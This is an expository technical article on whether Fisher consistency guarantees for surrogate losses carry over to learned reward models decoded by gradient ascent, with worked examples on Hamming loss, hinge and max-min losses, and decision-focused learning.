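# Can Fisher consistency certify a learned reward model that is optimised by gradient descent at decoding time?

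## What does Fisher consistency promise, and what is gradient decoding?

Fisher consistency is a property of loss functions used to train predictors. The measure that matters, such as the number of mistakes, is usually hard to minimise, so people minimise a smoother loss instead. If that loss is Fisher consistent, minimising it exactly also gives the best possible result on the original measure. The property has been a standard requirement in classification theory since the early 2000s.

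Gradient decoding happens after training, when the system has to produce an output. A trained network scores candidate outputs, and an algorithm starts from one of them and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Researchers have used the method to predict molecules and to steer the text of language models. Whether a guarantee about training losses still applies to an output found this way depends on its exact terms.

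### The best output for a given loss

The target loss L(z, y) is the cost of giving output z when the truth is y. Nobody knows y in advance, so the sensible way to compare candidates is by their average cost over all the truths that could go with the input x. This average is the conditional risk:

J(z|x) = E[L(z, Y) | X = x]

The Bayes-optimal output is the one with the lowest conditional risk. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018) formulate the problem this way in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses*. They keep outputs and truths in separate sets because the two can be different kinds of thing. In ranking, for example, the output is an ordering of documents, while the data record each document's relevance.

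Suppose a blurred photograph has two labels, the first for whether it shows an animal and the second for whether it shows a dog, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Among photographs that look exactly like this one, 40% show no animal (00), 30% show an animal that is not a dog (10), and 30% show a dog (11). The remaining combination, a dog but no animal (01), never occurs. The target loss is the number of wrong labels, known as the Hamming loss.

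| Output | Probability | Expected number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1.3 |

The answer 10 gets one label wrong if the truth is 00 and one if the truth is 11, so it averages 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 wrong labels. The answer 00 is right more often, but it gets both labels wrong when the photograph shows a dog (11), so it averages 0.9. The Bayes-optimal output is therefore 10, even though 00 is the most probable. This depends on the target loss. If any mistake makes the whole answer wrong, 00 is optimal, because it fails 60% of the time and 10 fails 70% of the time.

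### Surrogate losses and decoders

The number of mistakes a model makes changes only when one of its predictions changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The usual solution has three phases, which *Leveraging Low-Rank Relations Between Surrogate Tasks in Structured Prediction* (Luise, Stamos and colleagues, 2019) calls coding, learning and decoding. Coding turns each output into a vector. Learning fits a function g from inputs to vectors by minimising a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes. A decoder d then turns the vector g(x) back into an output.

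For the photograph, the code can be the pair of labels and the surrogate loss the squared distance. The best vector is the average of the true labels, (0.6, 0.3), because 60% of such photographs show an animal and 30% show a dog. A decoder that rounds each number at one half returns 10, the correct output. Nowak-Vila and colleagues' analysis confirms that the decoder can treat each label separately under the Hamming loss.

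If a different model has a separate score for each of the four complete outputs and learns the true probabilities exactly, a decoder that returns the highest-scoring output gives 00, while a decoder that uses those probabilities to minimise the expected number of mistakes gives 10. Only the second decoder is right, although both use the same trained network. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (Blondel, 2019) explains that the common losses for structured outputs are typically inconsistent under highest-score decoding, and that the proofs of consistency rely on "calibrated" decoders, which take the target loss into account. Consistency is therefore a property of a loss and a decoder together. The decoder can even be random, as in *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025), whose guarantees rely on randomised decoders that keep the expected target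 loss below the surrogate loss by a fixed fraction.

### The guarantee and its three idealisations

Write R(f) for the expected target loss of a predictor f over all inputs, and S(g) for the expected surrogate loss of g. Let f⋆ minimise R and let g⋆ minimise S. Ciliberto, Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *A Consistent Regularization Approach for Structured Prediction*, then state Fisher consistency as one equation:

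R(d ∘ g⋆) = R(f⋆)

Fisher consistency means that the exact minimiser of the surrogate, once decoded, does as well as any predictor could. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, add that this must hold for every data distribution.

The equation assumes unlimited data, since S is an average over the true distribution rather than a training set. It also lets g⋆ be any measurable function, which in practice means any function, while a real network can represent only some of them. Theorists make both assumptions deliberately. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, list three sources of error in classification (a finite sample, a limited set of functions, and the use of a surrogate) and remove the first two to study the surrogate alone.

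The remaining idealisation is an exact decoder. It is easy to miss in two-class problems, where the decoder only checks whether a number is positive. With structured outputs, exact decoding can require a great deal of computation. Ciliberto and colleagues define their decoder as the exact minimiser over every possible output, and they note that a ranking of 15 items already has about 10¹² possible outputs. For one common ranking measure, mean average precision, Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that exact decoding means solving a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard. The equation has no term for a decoder that fails to find the best output.

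### Three neighbouring ideas

*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) defined consistency for parameter estimation. A statistic is consistent if it equals the required parameter when calculated from the whole population. *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (Lin, 2001) extended the idea to classification, where the minimiser only needs to have the right sign. The animal label has a probability of 0.6, so its ideal score is 0.2 under the squared loss, 0.41 under the logistic loss, 0.20 under the exponential loss and 1 under the hinge loss. All four scores are positive, so they all decode to "yes".

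A calibration bound covers the case where training gets close to the minimum without reaching it. It has the form

R(d ∘ g) − R(f⋆) ≤ φ(S(g) − S(g⋆)),

where φ shrinks to zero as its argument does. The exchange rate can be poor. For the exponential loss, Bartlett and colleagues' formula implies that a surrogate risk only 0.01 above its minimum still leaves room for an error rate 14 percentage points above the best possible.

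H-consistency drops the assumption that every function is available and compares a model h only with others in a restricted set H, such as networks of a given kind. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use a bound that, in the notation above, reads

R(h) − R(H) + M ≤ Γ(S(h) − S(H) + N).

Here R(H) and S(H) are the lowest risks that any member of H achieves, and Γ takes the place of φ. The minimisability gaps M and N measure the risk added by using one member of H for all inputs instead of the best member for each input. Both gaps are zero when H contains every measurable function. For the ordinary multiclass logistic loss, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives Γ(t) = √(2t). *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) derives a bound for structured outputs that is linear in t, which is a better rate when t is small.

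### When the score is itself a trained network

So far we have assumed that someone has written L down. That is hard to do when the output is a molecule or a paragraph of text, so a common alternative is to train a function r̂(x, y), called a learned reward, that scores output y for input x. Many papers work with its negative, called an energy, which they minimise. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat rewards and energies as the same subject with opposite signs. They describe picking the best of several sampled answers and refining a single answer step by step as different ways to minimise the same energy.

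Gradient decoding is of the step-by-step kind. Labels and words are discrete and have no gradient, so the method first replaces them with points in a continuous space, a move known as relaxation. For two labels the space is the square of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithm then repeats the update

y ← P(y + η∇r̂(x, y)),

where ∇r̂ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the output, η is the step size, and P projects the result back to the nearest allowed point. At the end, rounding turns the point into a discrete output.

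Suppose the learned reward for the photograph is exactly right, so that it equals minus the expected number of wrong labels. On the square this is r̂ = 0.2u − 0.4v − 0.9, with u for the animal label and v for the dog label. The gradient is (0.2, −0.4) everywhere. From the centre (0.5, 0.5), with a step size of 1, the first update gives (0.7, 0.1). The second gives (0.9, −0.3), which is outside the square, and the projection moves it to (0.9, 0). The third, after projection, gives (1, 0), which is the Bayes-optimal output 10.

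Yang, Labeau and d'Alché-Buc (2024), in *Learning Differentiable Surrogate Losses for Structured Prediction*, do the same thing with molecules of up to nine atoms, which they predict from a text string describing the structure. One network maps molecules to points, and learns to place each molecule close to a copy of itself with some atoms removed and far from other molecules. Another network maps the string to a point in the same space. The decoder searches for the molecule whose point is nearest to the string's, so the learned reward is minus the squared distance between them. It represents each atom and bond as probabilities over its possible types, and the projection keeps them non-negative and summing to one. The search starts from the best match among the training molecules and finishes by taking the most probable type for each atom and bond.

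### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People can mean quite different things when they call a learned reward "consistent".

The ranking claim is about how the reward was trained. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and training minimises a smooth loss on the difference between the two scores. As Mohri and Zhong set it up, the target loss here is the error of putting a pair in the wrong order. If the training loss is consistent for ranking, an ideal reward orders each pair as the annotators usually would. (Mohri and Zhong dispute that this carries over to neural networks.)

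The training claim, that the learned reward can replace a hand-written loss, holds if the reward is a consistent surrogate for training a predictor. Yang and colleagues' learned distance fits the framework of Ciliberto and colleagues by construction, so an ideal predictor with an exact decoder would minimise the expected learned distance. But Yang and colleagues judge their results by graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the predicted molecule into the true one, and the theorem doesn't connect the learned distance to graph edit distance.

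Let ŷ be the output after the relaxation, a finite number of gradient steps and the rounding. The pipeline claim is that J(ŷ|x) equals the lowest conditional risk that any output achieves for x.

The photograph example shows how the ranking claim can hold while the pipeline claim fails. If we add the term u(1 − u)(1 − 2u) to the reward above, all four complete outputs keep their scores, because the term is zero whenever u is 0 or 1. The reward therefore still puts every pair in the right order. But the slope between those values changes, so small steps from the centre now take u down to about 0.28, where they stop, and rounding returns 00. No annotator could have caught this by comparing complete outputs, because the problem occurs at points like (0.5, 0.5), which don't correspond to any labelling.

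A perfect search doesn't guarantee the lowest risk either. If r̂ perfectly estimated each output's probability, the highest-scoring output would again be 00, which has 0.2 more wrong labels on average than the best output. Certifying an output means proving an upper bound on this excess, J(ŷ|x) minus the lowest achievable conditional risk. Of the three claims, only the pipeline claim would do this, by showing that the excess is zero.

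## Why does the guarantee hold when the loss is known?

When the loss has a known formula, the proof of Fisher consistency is short and covers almost any kind of output. *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings* (Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi, 2020) gives the proof in its most general form. One step uses the loss formula and has no obvious counterpart when the loss is a trained network.

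### The proof

Assume that the target loss can be written as an inner product,

L(z, y) = ⟨ψ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the vector ψ(z) depends only on the output and the vector φ(y) only on the truth. (An inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.) This is a weak assumption. If there are finitely many outputs and truths, the loss is just a table of numbers. Let φ(y) have a 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else, let ψ(z) be row z of the table, and the inner product picks out the right entry. So every loss on finite sets qualifies, as Ciliberto and colleagues pointed out in 2016. Many losses on infinite sets do too, including the absolute error and some distances between probability distributions.

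The Hamming loss on two labels has a more compact code. A single label with prediction z and truth y contributes z + (1 − 2z)y mistakes, so we can take

φ(y) = (1, y₁, y₂) and ψ(z) = (z₁ + z₂, 1 − 2z₁, 1 − 2z₂).

Training fits a function g to the vectors φ(Y) by squared error. For a given input x and any vector v,

E[‖φ(Y) − v‖² | x] = ‖v − g⋆(x)‖² + E[‖φ(Y) − g⋆(x)‖² | x], where g⋆(x) = E[φ(Y) | X = x].

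The last term doesn't depend on v, so the best prediction is the mean, g⋆(x). Now take the conditional risk and move the average inside the inner product, which linearity allows:

J(z|x) = E[⟨ψ(z), φ(Y)⟩ | x] = ⟨ψ(z), E[φ(Y) | x]⟩ = ⟨ψ(z), g⋆(x)⟩.

The decoder returns the output z that minimises ⟨ψ(z), g(x)⟩. If g equals g⋆, this quantity is the conditional risk of z, so the decoder returns the Bayes-optimal output, as Fisher consistency requires.

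For the blurred photograph, the label means give g⋆(x) = (1, 0.6, 0.3). The inner products equal the expected number of wrong labels for each labelling, and the labelling 10 has the lowest.

### One error bounds the error at every output

Suppose training stops a little short and the network estimates the label means as (0.45, 0.35).

| Output | True expected mistakes | Estimated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
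| 00 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| 01 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The decoder now returns 00, which costs 0.2 more mistakes on average than 10.

All four errors in the table come from the same two numbers. The network is off by −0.15 on the animal label and by +0.05 on the dog label, and the error at each output is some combination ±0.15 ± 0.05. None of them can exceed 0.2. The general version is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

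|⟨ψ(z), g(x)⟩ − J(z|x)| = |⟨ψ(z), g(x) − g⋆(x)⟩| ≤ c ‖g(x) − g⋆(x)‖,

where c is the greatest length of any ψ(z). The right-hand side doesn't mention z. A single error in the predicted vector therefore bounds the error at every output at once, including outputs that never occurred in training. With 30 labels, 30 numbers determine the errors at more than a billion outputs.

This works because the network has only one job, which is to estimate the average truth for x. It doesn't have to learn how the risk changes from one output to another, since the known loss supplies that through ψ. The algorithm of Ciliberto and colleagues makes the division of labour explicit. They fit g by kernel ridge regression, a method whose predictions are weighted sums of training examples, and the decoder then becomes

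f(x) = argmin over z of Σᵢ αᵢ(x) L(z, yᵢ).

The weight αᵢ(x) is learned and reflects how relevant training example i is to the new input, while the loss L(z, yᵢ) is exact for any z. Ciliberto and colleagues call this the "loss trick", because the algorithm never needs the vectors ψ and φ explicitly.

The guarantee covers only scores in which the input x and output z interact through ⟨ψ(z), g(x)⟩, with ψ fixed in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open what happens with features that depend on x and z jointly. A typical reward network has such features, because it takes both x and z as input and mixes them through many layers.

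### What an inexact decoder adds

The proof also assumes that the decoder finds the exact minimiser. Dropping that assumption takes a line of algebra, and the result holds for any learned reward, even one without the inner-product form.

The ideal reward for output z is −J(z|x), so let

e(z) = r̂(x, z) + J(z|x)

be the amount by which the learned reward overrates z. Let ŷ be the output that the decoder returns and z⋆ the Bayes-optimal output. Substituting J(z|x) = e(z) − r̂(x, z) at both outputs gives

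J(ŷ|x) − J(z⋆|x) = e(ŷ) − e(z⋆) + [r̂(x, z⋆) − r̂(x, ŷ)].

The decoding slack is δ = max over z of r̂(x, z), minus r̂(x, ŷ). Since z⋆ can't score higher than the maximum, the bracket is at most δ. Hence

J(ŷ|x) − J(z⋆|x) ≤ |e(ŷ)| + |e(z⋆)| + δ.

The excess risk is at most the sum of the reward's error at the decoded output, its error at the best output, and the decoding slack.

In the photograph example with the estimate (0.45, 0.35), the reward overrates 00 by 0.1 and underrates 10 by 0.2. An exact decoder has no slack, so the bound is 0.3, while the true excess is 0.2. If the search gets stuck at 10 instead, the slack is 0.1 and the bound rises to 0.5, but the true excess is zero because the search error cancels the estimation error. The bound doesn't account for this cancellation. The equality before the bound gives more information about direction, showing that reward errors do harm when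 they overrate the decoded output or underrate the best one.

For a known loss, uniform control takes care of both reward errors, since neither can exceed c‖g(x) − g⋆(x)‖. Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the mean of a quantity is at most the square root of its mean square, gives

excess target risk ≤ 2c √(S(g) − S(g⋆)) + E[δ].

If the decoder is exact, the last term vanishes and leaves the calibration bound that Ciliberto and colleagues prove. More training shrinks the square-root term but does not in general reduce E[δ], which depends on the search.

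Ciliberto and colleagues also show that, with a sufficiently flexible kernel and exact decoding, the risk of their predictor converges to the best possible as the training set grows, whatever the data distribution. If g⋆ is also regular enough to belong to the function space used in training, the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in the number of examples n, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

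The three-term inequality still holds for a general reward network, but we can no longer replace the two reward errors with c‖g(x) − g⋆(x)‖.

### How accurate does training have to be?

The constant c can vary widely with the choice of code, even when the loss is the same. For the Hamming loss on ten labels, with the vectors φ(y) scaled to length one, c is about 168 if the code has a coordinate for each of the 1,024 possible outputs, but 10 if it has one coordinate for each label and one constant coordinate.

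Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, study how accurately the surrogate must be minimised, using the calibration function H(ε). For a single input, H(ε) is the smallest excess surrogate risk compatible with an excess target risk of at least ε, over all distributions and allowed scores. Where H is convex, as in the cases below, training to within H(ε) of the minimum surrogate risk guarantees a target risk within ε of the best that the allowed scores can achieve. Larger values of H are better because the same guarantee then requires less accurate training. A calibration function gives the same kind of information as a calibration bound, read in the opposite direction.

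Their surrogate gives each of the k possible outputs a score f(z) and trains it to match minus the loss:

(1/2k) Σ_z (f(z) + L(z, y))².

The decoder returns the output with the highest score. Suppose some output is worse than the best one by ε. The smallest excess surrogate risk that makes the decoder choose it comes from raising its score by ε/2, lowering the best output's score by ε/2, and leaving the other scores unchanged. That risk is 2(ε/2)²/(2k) = ε²/(4k). Osokin and colleagues prove that H(ε) equals this value for the 0-1 loss, where any mistake makes the whole output wrong.

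The k in the denominator is the problem, because an error at two outputs is enough to ruin the prediction, but the surrogate averages that error over all k outputs. Osokin and colleagues compare this with the Hamming loss, which they divide by the number of labels T so that it lies between 0 and 1. The last column below gives the values for 20 yes/no labels (about a million possible outputs) and ε = 0.1.

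| Target loss | Allowed scores | H(ε) | Value for 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | Any | ε²/4k | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hamming | Any | Between ε²/4k and ε²/2k | 2.4 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hamming | Sums of one term per label | ε²/8T | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

All three surrogates are consistent, but with unrestricted scores, training has to get within a few billionths of the minimum before the theorem rules out a loss of 0.1. So in the worst case, consistency may guarantee very little about a model that anyone could train.

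Restricting the scores helps because it rules out isolated errors in a few outputs' scores, which can change the decoder's choice but barely affect the surrogate. If an output's score is a sum of one term per label, the scores of two outputs cannot change while the other million stay the same. Changing one label's term changes every output's score, so the surrogate reflects the full error. This makes the required accuracy about 26,000 times less strict. Osokin and colleagues' bound on the number of training examples grows with 1/H², so this factor is squared in the bound. Uniform control also comes from structure known in advance, which links the errors at different outputs.

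They also show that an inconsistent surrogate can be the better choice. Suppose the outputs fall into b large blocks, and the target loss mostly penalises choosing the wrong block, with a small weight η on choosing the wrong output within it. Forcing all scores in a block to be equal makes the surrogate inconsistent, and H(ε) is zero for ε up to η/2. Above η/2, H grows roughly as (ε − η/2)²/b, where the denominator is the number of blocks instead of the number of outputs. If an error of η/2 is tolerable, reaching it may take exponentially less effort.

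### Why the structured hinge loss can fail

Squared error ignores the target loss during training and brings it in at decoding. The structured hinge loss, used in structural support vector machines, builds the target loss into training. If v(z) is the score of output z, it is

S(v, y) = max over z of [L(z, y) + v(z)] − v(y).

The surrogate loss is zero only if the true output outscores every alternative by at least that alternative's target loss. It is never smaller than the target loss of the highest-scoring output, so minimising it looks safe.

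Minimising an upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee Fisher consistency, because the bound can be loose. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and we use the hinge loss as an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. If all scores are equal, the hinge loss is 1 whichever class is correct. If we raise the score of the most probable class by t, with t between 0 and 1, the loss becomes 1 − t when that class is correct and 1 + t when it isn't. The expected loss is then 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t, which increases with t. The minimiser therefore gives all three classes the same score. It would do so whichever class had the probability of 0.4, so no rule for breaking ties can recover which class is most probable.

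With probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same sum gives 1 − 0.2t, and the loss works as intended. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) prove more generally that if the target loss is a distance, the structured hinge is reliable whenever one output has a probability of at least one half. Two-class problems always meet this condition, but it is demanding when there are exponentially many outputs.

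Without a dominant output, consistency depends on the geometry of the target loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that consistency requires that, for any three outputs, some output z, possibly one of the three, lies exactly between each pair, so that L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂) and likewise for the other pairs. The 0-1 loss on three classes fails this condition because every pair of classes is at distance 1, with no third class between them. The Hamming loss on sequences whose labels have three or more possible values also fails, which rules out most tagging problems in language processing. Distances along a tree, such as the absolute difference between exam grades, meet the condition, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the structured hinge is consistent for them. The Hamming loss on two yes/no labels also meets the condition, so the problem would not have appeared in the photograph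 example.

Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, analyse a repair that Fathony and colleagues had proposed earlier for adversarial reasons. The hinge measures the cost of each alternative against the one truth that happened to occur. The max-min loss considers a whole distribution q over outputs and uses the lowest expected loss that any single answer could achieve under it:

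S(v, y) = max over q of [min over z of E_{Y′∼q} L(z, Y′) + Σ_z q(z)v(z)] − v(y).

For the three classes above, the expected losses are:

| Scores | Structured hinge | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.667 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With equal scores, the hardest distribution is the uniform one, under which any answer is wrong two-thirds of the time. Raising the score of the best class to 1 lowers the expected loss to 0.6, its minimum and also the lowest achievable error rate. In this example, minimising the max-min loss therefore gives the best class the highest score, while minimising the hinge loss does not. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the max-min loss is consistent in general.

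Their calibration bound is also linear, with the excess target risk at most C times the excess surrogate risk. For the 0-1 loss, C is the number of classes, so the bound is again useless when there are exponentially many outputs. For the Hamming loss with one score vector per label, C is the largest of the individual labels' constants, which is 2 for yes/no labels no matter how many there are.

In practice the repair made a modest difference. On a data set of letters with 26 classes, the test error fell from 14.6% with the structured hinge to 13.5% with the repair. On sequences of handwritten characters, it was 16.2% with both methods. The experiments did not closely match the ideal conditions that the theorem assumes.

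### Smooth losses and linear rates

Like the hinge loss, the max-min loss has kinks, which slow down optimisation. For convex problems, standard guarantees for gradient methods bound the error after T steps at about 1/T if the loss is smooth and 1/√T if it isn't. But smooth losses such as the logistic loss usually have weaker calibration bounds, which involve a square root. *Linear-Core Surrogates* proposes a way to combine smoothness with a calibration bound that avoids the square root.

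The idea is easiest to see with two classes. Let u be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is a straight line of slope −1 for u between −1 and 1, and joins smoothly onto curved tails outside. Suppose one class is more probable than the other by t, so that predicting the wrong class raises the error rate by t. On the straight part, moving u from 0 to 1 in favour of the better class lowers the expected loss by exactly t. A model on the wrong side of zero must therefore have an excess surrogate risk of at least t, which gives a linear bound with constant 1. The logistic loss is curved at zero, so the corresponding reduction is only about t²/2, which for t = 0.02 is 0.0002 instead of 0.02.

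The two-class result is sound, and it extends to restricted model sets as long as the models can produce any score at each input. The paper states the same linear bound for many classes and for structured outputs, but the proof fails in those cases. It sums the lowest expected loss for each pair of outputs, on the grounds that one set of scores can achieve all of these minima. The pairwise preferences do give a consistent order, but the best margin between A and B plus the best margin between B and C need not equal the best margin between A and C, so a single set of scores may not achieve every minimum.

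The stated bound fails for three classes with probabilities 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 when the loss has a logistic tail on the right and a straight line on the left. If each pair is considered separately, the best margins are about 1.10 between the first two classes, 2.06 between the second and third, and 2.13 between the first and third. But the first two margins imply a margin of 3.16 between the first and third classes, so all three cannot hold at once. The surrogate risk is instead minimised near the scores (2.27, 1.93, 0). At the scores (2.0986, 2.0987, 0), the decoder picks the second class, which raises the error rate by 0.02. The surrogate risk there is only about 0.004 above its minimum, but the bound requires it to be at least 0.02 above.

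A larger constant doesn't fix this. With probabilities 0.401, 0.399 and 0.20, a near-tie of the same kind adds 0.002 to the error rate and only about 0.00004 to the surrogate risk. The target excess is ten times smaller than before and the surrogate excess a hundred times smaller, which is the square-root rate again. The straight section protects the comparison between the top two classes, but their scores also depend on the curved terms that involve the third.

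The speed gains reported in the same paper don't rely on this theorem. Because the loss is a sum over pairs of outputs, training can sample pairs instead of searching for the worst alternative at every step. On synthetic sequences with 400 possible tags per position, this made each training batch 23 times faster than with a structural support vector machine. *Linear-Core Surrogates* describes an earlier way to get linear rates with a smooth loss, by Cao and colleagues (2025), whose bounds apply when the model can be any measurable function. Their losses generally require solving an inner optimisation problem, and they decode with a special link function instead of the usual highest-score rule.

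## Can a loss that is itself learned be Fisher consistent?

A learned loss can be Fisher consistent, and a theorem gives the condition for one family of learned losses. These losses are used in predict-then-optimise problems, where a model predicts unknown quantities and a solver then chooses the best action for those predictions. For example, an advertiser might predict how often each user will click on each of five websites, then choose two sites to advertise on. The theorem has limited practical value, because a loss that satisfies its condition did worse than random choice in one of the experiments published with it.

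### Fitting a loss to sampled predictions

Let y be the true quantities, v the predicted ones and d(v) the solver's choice. The solver acts as the decoder, and the target loss L(d(v), y) is the utility lost by acting on v instead of y. Like the number of mistakes in classification, this loss has no useful gradient, so researchers have mostly designed a smooth replacement by hand for each problem.

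Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, learn the replacement instead. For each training example they add random noise to the true y, which gives a set of imaginary predictions. They run the solver on each one and record how much utility the resulting decision loses. Then they fit a simple function of v to these numbers by least squares. The simplest choice is a weighted squared error,

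Σ_l w_l (v_l − y_l)²,

where the non-negative weights w_l are all that has to be learned. A large weight means that errors in that coordinate tend to spoil the decision. Each training example gets its own weights. Richer versions add terms for pairs of errors, or use different weights for predictions that are too high and too low. After this step the predictive model trains on the fitted losses and no longer needs the solver.

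All these forms are convex and have their minimum at v = y. Shah and colleagues also tried a four-layer neural network with neither property. Models trained with it scored 0.96 and 0.81 on two tasks, on a scale where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1. On the third task, choosing a stock portfolio, they scored −0.11, while models trained with ordinary squared error scored 0.32.

A minimum at the truth is not enough for Fisher consistency, though, because the same input can go with several truths.

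### A learned loss that leads to the wrong choice

*Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two options. Option A is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, option B is always worth 0.55, and the input does not help predict A's value. A is worth 0.5 on average, so B is the better choice.

The model can predict B's value exactly, so only the weight on A matters. Suppose the sampled errors in A's predicted value run from −0.6 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. The least-squares weight on A is then the sum of (error² × utility lost) divided by the sum of error⁴, which is 0.455.

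If A's true value is 0, the solver chooses wrongly only when the prediction for A exceeds 0.55. Of the sampled errors, only 0.6 causes this, and it reduces the value obtained by 0.55, so the weight is 0.36 × 0.55 / 0.455 = 0.435. If A's true value is 1, the solver chooses wrongly when the prediction falls below 0.55. The errors −0.5 and −0.6 cause this, and each reduces the value obtained by 0.45, so the weight is 0.45 × (0.25 + 0.36) / 0.455 = 0.603.

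The model has to give one prediction a for both cases, and it minimises

½ × 0.435a² + ½ × 0.603(a − 1)².

The minimum is at a = 0.603/(0.435 + 0.603) = 0.581. This is above 0.55, so the solver picks A and loses 0.05 on average. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

*Leaving the Nest* prints weights of 0.385 and 0.582, which give a prediction of 0.602 and the same wrong choice. But these weights don't follow from the 15 evenly spaced errors between −1 and 1 in its appendix. Least squares on those errors gives weights of 0.363 and 0.297, a prediction of 0.45, and the correct choice, B. The narrower range above still gives a valid counterexample, so the negative result stands, but the same utilities and form of loss can lead to either choice, depending on which errors one samples.

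### Weights that depend only on the input

A short lemma explains what went wrong. For one coordinate, the derivative of E[w(v − y)² | x] with respect to v is 2(vE[w|x] − E[wy|x]). Setting it to zero gives

v⋆ = E[wy|x] / E[w|x] = E[y|x] + Cov(w, y|x) / E[w|x],

provided the average weight is positive. The last term is a bias. In the counterexample the weight is larger when A is worth more, so the bias is positive and moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.581.

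*Leaving the Nest* fixes this by computing the weights from the input's features alone, with one network shared by all examples. The weight is then constant for a given x, so the covariance is zero and v⋆ = E[y|x]. If a decision's utility is linear in y, the solver can make the Bayes-optimal choice from this mean alone, just as with a known loss, so the learned loss is Fisher consistent.

Any positive weights that depend only on x would give the same guarantee, even weights chosen at random, and so would plain squared error. The theorem therefore shows that learning the weights preserves the guarantee, but not that it has any benefit.

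The linearity condition is a real restriction, as Liu (2026) illustrates in *Decision-Focused Learning* with the newsvendor problem of ordering stock before demand is known. Suppose demand is 0 or 100 with equal probability, each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 3. Ordering the mean, 50, costs 100 on average, while ordering 100 costs 50, so even a perfect prediction of mean demand leads to the wrong order.

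Weights that depend on the true costs can be safe if the prediction target changes too. For a linear objective, multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged, and the decision loss grows in proportion to the true costs. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, use these two properties to reweight the data distribution, and they report a Fisher-consistent loss that needs no solver during training. To see why this can work, suppose we weight each example by the length ‖y‖ of its cost vector and predict only the direction, y/‖y‖. The lemma then gives E[y|x]/E[‖y‖|x], which is the mean cost vector divided by a positive number, so the decision is right.

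Consistency can also break when the solver changes. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) study a solver that guards against prediction errors by adding a penalty (γ/2)‖z‖² to the predicted cost of decision z, and they derive a convex surrogate for it. If the costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean ȳ, and some regularity conditions hold, the surrogate's minimiser is 2ȳ for every γ. Doubling the costs offsets the penalty only up to a threshold value of γ.

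In their two-dimensional example, ȳ is (1, 1.5), the best decision is (−1, −2) with an expected cost of −4, and the threshold is 1.5. With γ = 1 the solver returns the best decision. With γ = 2 it returns (−1, −1.5), which has an expected cost of −3.25, and no amount of data removes the difference. A linear program gives the threshold for each input, but it requires ȳ, which is the quantity the model is meant to learn.

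*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) states that its surrogate for a similar robust problem is Fisher consistent "with high probability" if the predicted costs are centred. This is hard to read as consistency in the usual sense, because a loss either has that property for a given distribution or lacks it. Centring also seems unnatural for costs that are always positive, such as travel times.

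### Consistent losses that scored below random

*Leaving the Nest* tests its losses on a task called Cubic Top-K. Each item has a feature x between −1 and 1 and is worth 10x³ − 6.5x. A linear model has to pick the most valuable of 50 items. (The 2022 paper gives the range of x as 0 to 1, but squared error would then lead to good choices, contrary to the paper's results.) The scores below are again scaled so that 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect choice.

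| Training loss | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain squared error | −0.50 |
| Learned weights for each example | −0.95 |
| The same, with 2,048 sampled predictions | −0.96 |
| Learned weights from features only | −0.77 |
| Learned weights for each example, predictions sampled from trained models | 0.77 |
| Learned weights from features, predictions sampled from trained models | 0.77 |

Plain squared error and feature-based weights are both consistent, and both did worse than chance. The cause is the linear model. The most valuable items are usually near x = 1 and the least valuable near x = −1, but the curve slopes downwards in the middle. With x spread evenly over the range, the least-squares line has slope

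10E[x⁴]/E[x²] − 6.5 = 6 − 6.5 = −0.5.

The model therefore picks the item with the lowest x, which is close to the worst choice. If we weight each squared error by x² instead, the slope becomes 10E[x⁶]/E[x⁴] − 6.5 = 0.64, and the model picks the item with the highest x, which is close to the best. Both losses are Fisher consistent, and a model that could represent the cubic would predict every value exactly with either one. With a linear model, the choice depends on the weights.

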